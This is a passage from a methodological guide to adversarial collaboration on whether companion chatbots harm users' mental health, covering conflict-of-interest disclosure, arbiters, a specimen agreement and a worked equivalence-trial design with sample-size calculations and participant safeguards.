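The most common tie behind the 49% was an earlier collaboration, followed by funding, and employment was fairly rare. The figure is therefore not the share of research that companies paid for. Only 21% of individual authors had any tie, but most papers have several authors, and one author with a tie is enough for a paper to count. If each author independently had a 15% chance of a recent tie, 48% of four-author teams would include at least one author with a tie, as would 80% of joint teams of ten. Excluding everyone with a tie would rule out most joint teams, so requiring disclosure is more practical.

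These percentages also don't show that the ties changed anyone's findings. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. They suggest that industry may draw attention towards users' choices and away from product design. Ties were about as common in mental health research as in the field as a whole.

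A grant that ended four and a half years ago must be disclosed at *Science* but not at *Nature*, so a joint team should set its own period for its disclosure form. Five years is a sensible choice. The form should also ask for a full CV, because a web search could miss most of a person's company funding. When Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared journal editors' CVs with public records, they found only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editors in the public records.

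The list of companies also needs to change. If OpenAI were added under the same definition, the MIT researchers who ran the 2025 trial with OpenAI staff would have to disclose a tie in any chatbot paper they publish over the next few years, even if they never received money from the company.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not look for ties to campaign groups, so their study cannot show whether researchers disclose these ties any better. Such ties are easy to find in chatbot research. Fairplay (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, announced in February that it was joining the new AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition, which Zak Stein had founded. Other supporters included Prinstein and his university, the Center for Humane Technology and the Human Change Foundation. In the same announcement, Fairplay described its work to pass legislation on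 AI and children. It had recently joined more than 70 organisations in publishing a model bill on chatbots.

The AI Psychological Research Coalition, which held the October conference, has the same founder and main partners, but its name does not include "Harms". According to SmarterArticles, the coalition describes its literature review as "a joint effort to bridge research and advocacy", and conference participants agreed to coordinate funding opportunities and public relations support for research teams and nonprofit policy groups. Three organisations behind the coalition or its conference, the Center for Humane Technology, the Human Change Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, also endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI.

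The coalition's research could still be sound. The conference chose seven research areas, including dependence, social relationships and child development, and a skeptic could do excellent work on any of them. But accepting the coalition's money or publicity ties a researcher to organisations that want a particular law, just as accepting a chatbot company's money ties a researcher to an organisation that may not want it.

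Campaign ties can also affect the data. Fairplay invited people who had experienced "significant changes in behavior, mood, or relationships" after prolonged use of AI to send the coalition their stories for academic research. The wording covers both good and bad changes, but people who follow a group that warns about AI are more likely to have bad ones to report. Such stories can help researchers decide which harms to measure, but they can't show how common those harms are. Similarly, grateful letters collected by a company can't show how often its chatbot helps.

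The disclosure form should ask about equivalent ties on both sides.

| Kind of tie | To a company | To a campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | A job at a chatbot developer | A job at a group that lobbies for restrictions |
| Funding | A grant, free access to a model or shares | A grant, or publicity paid for by the group |
| Joint work | A paper with the company's staff | A report or model bill written with the group |
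| Legal work | Paid testimony for a company that users are suing | Paid testimony for the users |
| Formal role | A seat on a company's advisory board | A seat on a campaign's advisory board |

The list leaves out conference attendance. According to SmarterArticles, more than 75 academics from 45 universities were due to attend the October conference, and treating them all as campaigners would be as unreasonable as treating everyone who attends a company's conference as its agent.

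Some proponents will object to having their ties treated like a company's, since a company may have far more money at stake and a charity has no product to sell. They may be right that their ties pose less risk, but an organiser who decides in advance that one kind of tie is harmless is taking a side. The organiser should instead publish the amounts and let readers judge.

### Step 3: Choose the adversaries and the arbiter

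Isch and colleagues surveyed former collaborators, who often advised choosing an adversary carefully and looking for someone respectful, curious and willing to learn from an opponent. An organiser who follows this advice too closely may end up with two reasonable people who hardly disagree. A more committed opponent will check more thoroughly for an unfair comparator and has more influence over colleagues, but is also more likely to stall, walk out or reject the result.

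Organisers can use the declarations from step 1 to manage this trade-off. Suppose one candidate expects chatbots to raise loneliness by 0.15 standard deviations and another expects no change. A trial of about 1,400 people would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If two moderates expect rises of 0.05 and 0.02, their predictions are only 0.03 apart, and a trial would need about 35,000 people to have the same chance of distinguishing them. An organiser who has the budget for 1,400 participants should pass over the moderates, even if they would be pleasant to work with, and consider temperament only when choosing among candidates whose predictions are far enough apart to test.

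Each side should include both senior and junior researchers. Isch and colleagues suggest that senior researchers, who have the most invested in a theory, will make sure that the study represents it fairly, while junior researchers are less committed to it and can help resolve conflicts. In one of the projects they surveyed, a junior researcher from one camp planned to spend time in the opposing laboratory and work with a junior colleague there on studies that might explain the conflicting results. But a junior researcher whose next job depends on a professor's reference will find it hard to report that the professor was wrong, so junior researchers should not be the only people who analyse the data.

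Many suitable people will hesitate to join an adversarial collaboration. *Keep your enemies close*, a 2022 article by Cory Clark and three co-authors, acknowledges that researchers are often reluctant at first, and recommends making such collaboration a regular part of peer review. These projects have mostly started by chance. Participants in the survey described some that began as a bet with a close colleague or as an alternative to writing a critical comment on a paper. A funder could make recruitment less dependent on chance by reserving a grant for teams that include both sides. Some applicants would be tempted to recruit a friend as a token opponent, which is another reason to rate allegiances independently.

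The arbiter settles disputes over the design and keeps the project moving. The three arbiters in the survey described pausing heated meetings, negotiating with each side in separate email threads and pressing busy people to meet deadlines. One also analysed the data without knowing which condition was which.

Both sides have to trust the arbiter, so a prominent expert on technology and mental health may be a poor choice. In Bak-Coleman and colleagues' data, researchers with six or more papers on social media in leading journals almost always had a tie to industry, and so did about a third of the academic editors. A better candidate might be a statistician who has run trials in another field, with one adviser from each side to explain the technical points. The arbiter should complete the same disclosure form as everyone else. Both sides should share the fee, or the funder should pay it, since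 the forensic experiment showed that experts' judgments can shift towards the side they think has hired them.

The arbiter also needs a method for deciding, such as final-offer arbitration, which is used in pay disputes. Each side submits one written proposal, and the arbiter must choose one of them unchanged. This gives both sides a reason to propose something an outsider would find fair, whereas splitting the difference rewards exaggerated demands. For example, if skeptics propose comparing a chatbot with nothing at all and proponents propose comparing it with a sensible solitary pastime, the arbiter will probably choose the proponents' proposal. The method works less well for technical choices, where both proposals could be unsound, so the arbiter should be able to reject both and ask for new ones.

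### Step 4: Write the agreement

Participants in the survey recommended an agreement that serves "almost as a contract". The best-known model comes from Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, who included a set of rules for joint research in their paper on the Linda problem. The rules, often called Kahneman's, are roughly these:

- The two sides agree on a first study and try to name results that would change their minds, at least a little. They also say in advance how they would explain results that went against them, and the arbiter records the answers.
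- If they disagree about somebody's unpublished data, the first study includes a replication that both accept.
- They expect the first study to be inconclusive, so each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results.
- Everyone is an author. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the agreed conclusions, and each side can add its own discussion, up to a length fixed beforehand.
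- The arbiter controls the data and may publish with one side if the other stops cooperating. The paper must then explain what happened.
- The work proceeds quickly, to agreed deadlines, because delay encourages quarrels.
- The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish, and warns editors that a demand for major revisions could be impossible to meet.

Kahneman was right to want the adversaries' explanations in writing. People who dislike a result soon think of a reason the study was never a fair test, and may sincerely believe they thought so all along. A skeptic will find it harder to reinterpret a written statement, such as "a rise in loneliness among people assigned to the chatbot would mean I was wrong about the average user", than a remembered conversation.

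Some of the rules need updating. A registered report solves the problem of revisions better than a warning to editors. Isch and colleagues also recommend registered reports for joint studies because such studies tend to produce modest, qualified findings that reviewers may find dull. The rule about extra experiments needs care too. A chatbot team should combine both sides' proposals in a single randomised trial to avoid the confusion that followed the extra experiments on Linda.

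Kahneman's rules don't specify who may veto which parts of the design. Each side needs a veto over the condition it believes in, since nobody else can certify that it is a genuine version. Skeptics could veto a system prompt that made the chatbot absurdly flattering, and proponents could veto a dose too small to cause harm. These vetoes should expire when the first participant enrols. After that, only an independent safety monitor should be able to stop the trial, and only if participants are being harmed.

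A side that fears the result might also use its veto to stall, rejecting one version after another. The agreement therefore needs a deadline for approving the design, after which the arbiter decides or the project ends. If it ends, the arbiter should publish the draft protocol with a list of the points the parties couldn't agree on. This would help the next team and provide some of the missing evidence on how often joint studies fail.

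No one outside the arbiter's office, including employers and funders, should be able to veto publication. An employer's lawyers may be able to overrule an employee's promise to publish, so any company or campaign group with staff on the team should itself sign the agreement. A company that also supplies user records will need separate terms for them.

### Recording beliefs before the results

The most useful prediction in an agreement is how strongly each possible result would support one side over the other. This can be expressed as a ratio:

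ratio = probability of the result if chatbots do harm / probability of the result if they do not

Under Bayes' rule, each side then multiplies its odds of harm by this ratio.

Both sides first need to define harm. In this example, harm means a rise in loneliness of 0.15 standard deviations, and the alternative is no change. The organiser sorts the possible results into three groups, and the two sides estimate how likely each would be. The probabilities below are invented.

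| Result | Probability if harm | Probability if no harm | Ratio | Believer, starting at 80% | Doubter, starting at 20% | Undecided reader, starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear harm | 60% | 10% | 6 | 96% | 60% | 86% |
| Unclear | 30% | 30% | 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Negligible effect | 10% | 60% | 1/6 | 40% | 4% | 14% |

The believer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that there is harm, and the doubter starts with odds of 1 to 4. A result that is six times more likely if there is harm than if there isn't raises the believer's odds to 24 to 1, or 96%, and the doubter's to 6 to 4, or 60%. If the trial finds a negligible effect, both divide their starting odds by six, which takes the believer to 40% and the doubter to 4%.

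After a finding of clear harm, the two parties are still 36 percentage points apart, and neither has made a mistake. Their starting beliefs reflect everything they knew before the trial, such as earlier studies, patients they had treated and the history of other technologies. An agreement that required them to reach the same final belief would have to settle their disagreements about all of that too. The ratio concerns only what this trial would find if one side or the other were right, and two people with opposite beliefs can agree on that. Readers can also apply the ratio to their own starting beliefs.

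McQueen and Müller cite Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston's 2023 article on Bayesian adversarial collaboration for the related aim of identifying outcomes that would at least reduce a side's confidence. The ratios make it easy to check whether a candidate has identified such an outcome. On the figures above, the believer should expect a 20% chance of finishing at 40%, and the doubter a 20% chance of finishing at 60%. A candidate who cannot name any result that would count against their view is not ready to take part.

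The two sides have to agree on a likelihood ratio for every possible result, because one result can be stronger evidence than its opposite. In a trial with an 80% chance of detecting real harm and a 5% chance of a false alarm, a positive result is 16 times likelier if there is harm than if there isn't, but a null result is only 4.75 times likelier if there is no harm than if there is. Skeptics should know before they join such a trial that a null result would support their view less strongly than a positive result would support the other side's.

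Allegiance can influence the ratios too. A proponent may insist that a null result would mean little because half an hour a day is too short. If so, the two sides have found a design flaw they can still correct, perhaps by increasing the dose. If they still cannot agree, the arbiter should record both ratios so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on which ratio is used.

After the trial, the arbiter can ask everyone for their new probability and publish it next to the one their earlier answers implied. A believer whose answers implied 40% may still report 75%, but has to explain what the recorded ratio left out.

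### Disputes over concepts

Recorded probabilities don't help when the two sides expect the same data but disagree about what to call it. McQueen and Müller's five-step template suits such disputes better. One person or team advocates a theory, argument or policy proposal, and another criticizes it. Here, the advocate might claim that strong attachment to a chatbot is harmful even if the user's mood, friendships and work do not suffer.

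1. The advocate and critic identify exactly where they disagree and what kind of argument would move them. They might discover that the advocate is thinking of lost opportunities, while the critic counts only distress.
2. The critic builds the strongest version of the claim and practises defending it, perhaps in talks, while the advocate corrects any misunderstanding. A skeptic might argue that someone who could have had close friends has lost something even if they never miss it.
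3. The critic develops objections, and the advocate checks that they apply to the version just agreed. One objection might be that people also become deeply attached to pets and to characters in novels, and nobody treats that as an injury.
4. The advocate replies using only ideas already published in defence of the claim. The two repeat steps 3 and 4 until they reach an outcome that meets the test in step 5.
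5. Either the critic concedes that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the advocate concedes that the claim needs revising. Both can happen, for different objections.

In this example, the advocate might drop the general claim and argue instead that attachment is harmful when a company can alter or withdraw the companion at will. That would be progress because the revised claim is narrower and researchers could study part of it, for instance by following users after a company changes its chatbot.

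McQueen and Müller developed the template in two linked projects, taking turns as the advocate of their own theory and the critic of the other's. In the first, with the physicist Ian Durham as a neutral mediator, they examined a proposal about consciousness and quantum physics that McQueen had helped develop. They found that it needed surprisingly many extra terms even in a minimal test case. Opponents in the chatbot dispute could also swap roles, so that the skeptic must next defend the claim that attachment is harmless unless it causes measurable damage.

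A trial team should not copy the template's standard for when to publish. McQueen and Müller consider that there is nothing worth publishing yet if the advocate answers every objection easily. This keeps dull papers out of journals, but readers will hear about theories that needed repair or a clever defence and seldom about weak objections that failed. Opponents whose objections are all answered easily should at least post a short public note, so that others do not spend time on the same objections.

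### A specimen agreement

The following agreement is for a trial of companion chatbots. A court would probably never enforce most of it, so the parties should publish it with the preregistered plan, where anyone can compare it with what they later do. The periods and word limits are only examples.

1. Question. We will test whether daily conversation with a companion chatbot makes adults lonelier than an agreed alternative activity. We will not present the result as evidence about children or people in crisis.
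2. Interests. Each of us has declared the result we expect and every tie to a chatbot company or a campaign on chatbots in the past five years, with amounts. We will publish these declarations and report any new tie within 14 days.
3. Arbiter. Both sides have approved the arbiter, whose fee does not depend on the result. If we cannot settle a point of design within 14 days, each side will submit one proposal, and the arbiter will choose between them or ask for new ones.
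4. Fair conditions. The skeptics must approve the chatbot and its instructions. The proponents must approve the dose, and both sides must approve the alternative activity. These approvals become final when the first participant enrols.
5. Predictions. Before enrolment, we will agree on the smallest effect of interest and on how strongly each possible result would favour either side. Each of us will also give the arbiter a starting probability of harm and an explanation of any result that would contradict our view.
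6. Data. The arbiter will hold the data. Neither side will see results by group before the preregistered analysis is complete, and both will then receive the same anonymised copy on the same day.
7. Deadlines. We will finish the protocol within four months and the first draft of the paper within three months of the final questionnaire. If one side is more than 30 days late, the arbiter may proceed without it.
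8. Further tests. After the results, each side may propose one further experiment. If we can fund them, we will combine the two in a single randomised trial.
9. Authorship. Everyone who completes the work will be an author. The arbiter will write the introduction and results, and each side may add a discussion of up to 1,000 words, which the other side may not edit.
10. Publication. We will publish the findings whatever they are. No party, employer or funder may prevent or delay this, and if no journal has accepted the paper within six months of the first draft, the arbiter will post it publicly.
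11. Withdrawal. Anyone may leave and remove their name from the paper. Their predictions will stay on the record, and the paper will state when they left and the reason they gave.

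## A randomised trial run by both sides, with numbers

Suppose two camps have signed an agreement like this one. They want to test whether using a companion chatbot every day for three months changes adults' loneliness, compared with another activity that both camps accept. The teams, budget and thresholds in the trial below are imaginary, but most of its procedures come from real trials.

A recent experiment suggests the effect might be small. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group (p = 0.028). This implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.19, which ranges from almost no effect to nearly twice the estimate. The researchers had planned their trial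 to detect a difference of 0.3, so a joint team needs a more precise trial to narrow this range. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and a companion chatbot could have a different effect.

### Two chatbots and an alternative activity

The camps disagree about which chatbot would make a fair test, so the trial includes two. Harm proponents specify one that remembers past conversations, expresses affection and urges users to come back, like the companion apps they worry about. Harm skeptics specify one that also remembers and listens, but never claims to have feelings and encourages people to see their friends. A third group does word puzzles. Everyone spends half an hour a day on their activity for 12 weeks.

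To keep the proponents' version realistic, the joint team could first score popular companion apps on how strongly they seek a relationship with the user, as Kirk and colleagues did for 100 AI models on a scale from 1 to 10. The proponents' version would have to score within the apps' range. Pilot users should find the skeptics' version about as engaging as an ordinary assistant, because regulators would learn little from testing a chatbot too dull for anyone to choose.

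The puzzles are modelled on the word games Guingrich and Graziano used, which matched the chatbot in being solitary, typed activities on a similar website, with similar rewards for coming back. Puzzles also take up as much of the evening as a chatbot does, so proponents who think the main harm is lost time should object before they approve the comparator. Fang and colleagues could not rule out holidays and seasons as explanations, so all three groups in this trial start in the same weeks, which means both affect them equally.

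### The equivalence test and the sample size

A non-significant result does not show that an effect is absent, but researchers often treat it as if it did. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and in almost all of them the researchers had drawn that conclusion from a non-significant result.

In an equivalence test, researchers start by assuming that the true difference is at least as large as the smallest effect of interest, and see whether the data rule this out in both directions. If the camps agree on a smallest effect of 0.10 standard deviations, a chatbot passes when the whole 90% interval for its effect lies between −0.10 and 0.10. Lakens gives a formula for the number of people needed in each group:

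n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.645)² / 0.10² ≈ 2,165

The first 1.645 limits the risk of calling a true effect of 0.10 negligible to 5%. The second gives the trial 90% power, a 90% chance of passing if the true effect is zero. An estimate can miss the range on either side, so the remaining 10% risk is split into 5% for each side, and 1.645 is the value that corresponds to 5%.

The team can reduce this number by adjusting for each person's loneliness at the start. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.7, the starting score accounts for 0.7² = 49% of the variance in final scores, leaving 51% unexplained. The trial then needs 2,165 × 0.51, or about 1,104 people per group. If 20% drop out, the team has to recruit 1,104 / 0.8 = 1,380 per group, or 4,140 for all three.

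These assumptions are fairly optimistic. Over three months the correlation might be only 0.5, which would require about 2,030 recruits per group. A correlation of 0.7 with 40% dropout would require 1,840. Zhao and colleagues lost 20% of their participants in about three weeks.

The 90% power also applies only if the true effect is exactly zero. If chatbots raise loneliness by 0.05, half the agreed margin, this trial has only a 50% chance of finding the effect negligible. A 90% chance would require about 3,500 completers per group. Skeptics who expect a tiny harm should ask for the larger trial or accept that the result may well be unclear.

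The trial could be smaller if it tested only whether any harm is below 0.10. It would then need 1,713 people per group before the adjustments and about 1,090 recruits per group after them. But a chatbot that made people much less lonely would also pass this test, so passing would not show that its effect was negligible.

### Bargaining over the margin

The margin determines how much the trial costs and how large an effect counts as "negligible". The table is based on a cost of $300 per recruit. As in the earlier example, severe loneliness begins two standard deviations above the average. The last column gives the number of extra cases there would be if the true effect were as large as the margin.

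| Margin | Completers per group | Recruits for three groups | Cost | Extra severe cases per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4,416 | 16,560 | $5.0 million | 280,000 |
| 0.10 | 1,104 | 4,140 | $1.2 million | 600,000 |
| 0.20 | 276 | 1,035 | $0.3 million | 1.3 million |

Doubling the margin from 0.10 to 0.20 cuts the cost by three-quarters but makes the test much easier to pass. In the larger trial, a chatbot passes only if the estimated change in loneliness is within 0.05 of zero, while in the smaller one it passes with an estimated rise of 0.09. The smaller trial could also easily miss harm, because an effect must be at least 0.17 for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it, compared with 0.085 in the larger one.

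Skeptics will usually want a wide margin and proponents a narrow one, and both have respectable arguments. Skeptics can argue that the margin should depend on what people notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* describes a threshold of 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre pain scale, the change at which patients with back pain say they feel slightly better rather than the same. A pilot study could find the equivalent for loneliness, which might be much larger than 0.10. Proponents can point to the last column of the table.

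Two other ways of setting the margin are easier but weaker. Lakens suggests that researchers without a better basis use the smallest effect they have the resources to detect. Ibrahim and colleagues' margin of 0.15 for warning labels was also the smallest difference they had planned their experiment to detect. This is practical, but researchers with a small budget could then define a large effect as negligible. Researchers can also choose a figure without a substantive basis. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a study that used 0.10 because its researchers could find no such basis for any figure.

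The range does not have to be symmetrical, so the two sides could set the limit at 0.10 for harm and 0.20 for benefit if both think an overlooked harm matters more. Skeptics might accept a narrow margin in return for a promise that the paper's abstract will report a pass as evidence against average harm, and proponents might accept a wider margin in return for a longer daily dose.

The two sides can also make the choice of margin matter less by reporting the smallest margin at which the chatbot would have passed. If the estimated rise is 0.02 and the 90% interval runs from −0.03 to 0.07, the chatbot passes at any margin above 0.07, and readers can apply their own margin.

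Whatever margin they choose, the two sides should also state it in questionnaire points. Lakens notes that a margin set in standard deviations equals a different number of points if a sample's scores vary more or less than expected. Guingrich and Graziano used a loneliness scale that runs from 0 to 60. If its standard deviation were 12, a margin of 0.10 standard deviations would be 1.2 points, slightly more than one answer moving one step, for example from "rarely" to "sometimes".

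### A site for each camp

The trial can also measure allegiance. Proponents run one site and skeptics run the other, and both sites include all three groups. Because the trial takes place online, the arbiter can randomly assign each participant to a site as well as to an activity. Staff at the site explain the activity by video, send reminders, answer questions and telephone people who stop. Both sites use the same software and questionnaires. For each chatbot, the quantity of interest is:

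site difference = (chatbot − puzzles, proponents' site) − (chatbot − puzzles, skeptics' site)

If chatbot users finish 0.12 standard deviations lonelier than puzzle players at the proponents' site and 0.02 lonelier at the skeptics' site, the site difference is 0.10 and the average effect is 0.07. Averaging cancels the bias if the two camps bias their results equally in opposite directions, but leaves half of it if only one camp's results are biased.

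With 1,104 completers per group, each site has 552 per group. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an estimate, is:

√(4 × 0.51 / 552) ≈ 0.061

A difference must be about 2.8 standard errors, or 0.17, for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect a site difference of 0.10, the team would need about 3,200 completers per group, or 12,000 recruits in all. *Subgroup analyses in randomized trials* (Brookes, Whitely and colleagues, 2004) found that a trial with an 80% chance of detecting an overall effect has only a 29% chance of detecting an interaction of the same size.

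The trial would have about a 69% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 between sites, the average that Dragioti and colleagues found in therapy trials. The real difference may well be smaller, because the camps have already agreed on the chatbots, the comparator, the dose and the questionnaires, so preferences can affect the results only through what the staff say and do. If the sites' results are close, the shared rules have probably worked, but the researchers may still have strong allegiances.

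Psychiatrists and psychologists tried a similar design in the 1990s. *Cognitive behavioral group therapy vs phenelzine therapy for social phobia* (1998) reports a trial with 133 patients at two clinics, one known for drug treatment and the other for cognitive behavioural therapy. Both clinics gave all four treatments: the drug phenelzine, group therapy, a placebo pill and a supportive discussion group. In *Cognitive-Behavioral Group Therapy versus Phenelzine in Social Phobia*, Liebowitz, Heimberg and colleagues (1999) explain that this seemed necessary because of earlier studies of panic disorder. Cognitive behavioural therapy had done better than one drug at a centre that favoured psychotherapy, but worse than another drug in a study by an investigator who favoured medication.

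The two clinics obtained similar results, but the trial was too small for this to mean much. 67 patients received the drug or the group therapy, about 17 per treatment at each clinic. Without adjusting for starting scores, the team could reliably have detected a difference between the clinics' results only if it was at least about 1.4 standard deviations, roughly nine times Dragioti's average.

Even a clear difference between sites may have nothing to do with allegiance. *Cognitive therapy vs medications in the treatment of moderate to severe depression* reports a trial in which medication did better than therapy at one university but not elsewhere. The researchers attributed this partly to the patients there and partly to the therapists' experience. Randomly assigning participants to sites removes the first explanation, and giving both sites' staff the same training makes the second less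 likely.

A single site per camp still gives weak evidence about allegiance, because the standard error of 0.061 covers only chance differences between participants. Suppose effects also vary between sites of the same camp with a standard deviation of 0.05, perhaps because some staff are more persuasive. The true standard error would then be about 0.093. Dividing each camp's participants among four sites would reduce it to about 0.070.

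The social anxiety trial by Leichsenring and colleagues balanced allegiance but did not measure it. According to *Do Patient Characteristics Predict Outcome of Psychodynamic Psychotherapy for Social Anxiety Disorder?*, separate clinics delivered the two therapies at each of five German universities, and the local investigators included experts in both. Mixed teams like these are simpler to organise than the two-site design and should reduce bias, but nobody can tell afterwards by how much. The two-site design uses the same number of participants and loses almost no precision on the main question, so a funder who can manage the extra coordination should choose it.

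### Blinding

The reporting checklist in Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, requires researchers to state who was blinded after assignment and how. Participants will know which activity they have, but the team need not tell them that there are two chatbots or what results anyone expects. In *Comparing systemic therapy and cognitive behavioral therapy for social anxiety disorders*, patients similarly learn the general aims and procedures but not the hypotheses. The consent form must still warn everyone that some people may feel worse or become attached, and the team should explain the full design afterwards.

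Participants may still guess the hypothesis, or staff may hint at it. At the end of the trial, the team can ask participants which result they think the researchers expected. If participants at the proponents' site answer "harm" more often than those at the skeptics' site, the staff have probably influenced them, even if the two sites' loneliness scores are similar.

The main outcome is an online questionnaire, which needs no rater. If the team also interviews people about their social lives, the interviewers should belong to neither site. Liebowitz and colleagues coached patients not to mention their treatment, and their raters avoided asking about side effects that might reveal it. Interviewers in a chatbot trial can likewise ask about friends and family without asking how participants spend their half-hour. The statistician should see groups and sites only as codes until the analysis program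 is final.

Blinding guards against a false finding of harm better than against a false finding of no harm. Lakens points out that even a blinded experimenter can lower the quality of the data in every group. Careless briefings and rushed questionnaires tend to make the groups look alike, which is the result skeptics expect. Proponents therefore have the most to gain from strict checks on how sites run the trial.

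### Checking what participants received and did

An automated grader can check whether each chatbot behaves as its designers intended. Luettgau and colleagues used a language model to read their transcripts and found that 98.5% of conversations followed the assigned condition. A joint team could require at least 95% to do so, and have one reader from each camp check the same random sample of transcripts without knowing which site each one came from.

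Participants may also ask a chatbot to change its manner. When Kirk and colleagues simulated such requests, chatbots that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a 10-point scale, while those whose internal activity the researchers had altered shifted by less than 0.25 points. Altering internal activity is much safer for this trial, because a lonely participant could use such requests to turn the skeptics' chatbot into the proponents' if it relied on written instructions.

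Guingrich and Graziano had participants submit time-stamped screenshots at the start and end of each session, and participants completed their activity on an average of 6.6 days a week. A purpose-built app can record sessions automatically, and should count messages as well as minutes because someone may leave it open without using it. The puzzle group also has to avoid companion chatbots. Zhao and colleagues used a browser extension that blocked 36 AI services and detected ChatGPT messages sent from any device, but only 81% of the participants who finished in the two-week group complied fully.

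Poor compliance makes harm look smaller. Suppose a chatbot raises its users' loneliness by 0.10, but 20% of the people assigned to it never use it and 10% of the puzzle group use a companion chatbot anyway. The expected difference between the groups falls to 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.07, and the chance of wrongly finding the effect negligible rises from 5% to about 26%. The camps should therefore agree that the team will not report a negligible effect if the gap in use between the groups falls below, say, 80 percentage points.

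Payment affects who stays in a trial. Zhao and colleagues offered the two-week group $80 for complying and the one-day group $5.71, in proportion to the time they gave up. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the one-day group. If the extra people who left the one-day group were half a standard deviation lonelier than those who remained, their absence would shift the comparison by about 0.07 standard deviations. Zhao and colleagues got similar estimates when they adjusted for dropout, but adjustment works only if the recorded information predicts who leaves. A joint team should pay all groups the same, mainly for answering questionnaires, and keep surveying people who abandon their activity.

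### Protecting participants

The CONSORT checklist also covers how researchers define and assess harms, and any rules for stopping the trial early. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers, and people pressed it only because of technical problems. That is reassuring, but someone slipping into a delusion may not think anything is wrong. The trial team therefore also needs short weekly questions about mood, sleep and suicidal thoughts, and a clinician who can contact anyone whose answers are worrying.

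Luettgau and colleagues used a filter to check every chatbot reply for harmful advice before participants saw it. The filter and a later manual review identified 0.09% of replies as potentially harmful. Without the filter, about 1% of participants would have seen at least one such reply during one 20-minute conversation. If the risk were the same each day and independent across days, about 56% would see one over 84 daily conversations. A three-month trial therefore needs a filter, but the filter also makes the chatbot safer than a product without one. Both camps should approve the filter, and the team should report what it blocked in each group.

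If a clinician tells someone to stop using the chatbot, that person should still answer the final questionnaire and count as a member of the original group. Otherwise the team's estimate of harm would leave out the people who were harmed most.

An independent safety monitor should examine the results once half the participants have finished. A strict threshold for stopping, such as p < 0.001, reduces the risk of ending the trial because of chance. At the halfway point, a rise in loneliness of about 0.14 standard deviations would meet that threshold. The monitor should also be able to stop the trial at any time after serious incidents, even if the average effect is not significant. Neither camp should see the interim results. The trial should not stop early because the effect looks negligible, since harm may take the full three months to develop.

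### When a company replaces the model

A company may update or withdraw a chatbot in the middle of a trial. Luettgau and colleagues recorded the exact version of GPT-4o they used, so readers can see what was tested, but that version may not stay available. Kirk and colleagues used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so no company could change it during their study. They acknowledge that it was far smaller than the leading systems. A frozen open-weight model is better for this trial because the team also needs to control each chatbot's manner precisely.

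If the camps insist on a commercial model, they should ask the company to keep one version running. They should also send that version the same test questions every week to detect unannounced changes. If the company withdraws it, the team should move everyone in that group to the replacement on the same day, report the switch, and compare the people who finished before the switch with those who finished after. Random assignment still protects the overall comparison with the puzzle group, but the result applies to a mixture of two models.

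### Readings agreed in advance

Lakens describes four possible outcomes of combining an equivalence test with an ordinary significance test: the effect may be found to be different from zero, negligible, both or neither. *Applying a synergistic mindsets intervention to an esports context* also includes a planned minimum-effect test, which checks whether an effect is clearly larger than the smallest effect of interest. With all three tests, the camps can agree what each result would mean. The table applies to either chatbot and assumes 1,104 completers per group. Its last four columns give the chance of each result for different true effects on loneliness.

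| Estimated rise in loneliness | Agreed reading | True effect 0 | True effect 0.05 | True effect 0.10 | True effect 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | Possible or clear benefit, by the same rules as for harm | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.05 to 0.05 | Negligible | 90% | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | Undecided | 2.5% | 12% | 4% | 0% |
| 0.06 to 0.15 | Some harm, which may or may not be negligible | 2.5% | 38% | 86% | 5% |
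| Above 0.15 | More than negligible harm | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

Zhao and colleagues' estimate of 0.10 would fall in the fourth row. If the true effect is exactly 0.10, the trial will probably produce that result, detecting harm without showing whether it is large enough to matter. The camps could agree to recruit more people in that case, provided they choose the number and the statistical correction before the trial starts.

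They also need to agree how to read the two chatbots and the two sites together.

| Combined result | Agreed reading |
|---|---|
| Both chatbots have a negligible effect | Counts against proponents' claim about the average user, for these chatbots and this dose |
| Only the proponents' chatbot does more than negligible harm, and a direct comparison of the two chatbots confirms the difference | The design of the chatbot matters, and skeptics may not cite their own version to defend products like the other |
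| Both chatbots do more than negligible harm | Counts against skeptics, who designed one of them |
| Both chatbots bring more than negligible relief | Counts against proponents, who designed one of them |
| The sites' effects differ significantly | The paper gives each site's result equal prominence, and the camps look for the cause before claiming a general effect |
| The gap in use is below the agreed minimum | The team may report harm or relief, but not a negligible effect |

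## Rare severe harms and access to company records

A trial that can detect a small change in average loneliness can still miss a rare, severe harm. The joint trial needed 2,165 people per group before any adjustment for starting scores. If daily chatbot use triggered a psychotic episode (a loss of touch with reality) in 1 in 10,000 users, a group of that size would have about 0.2 cases on average and an 80% chance of having none.

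Seeing none would not show that chatbots are safe. To find the highest rate, p, that is still reasonably compatible with no cases among n people, researchers ask at what rate such a result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / n

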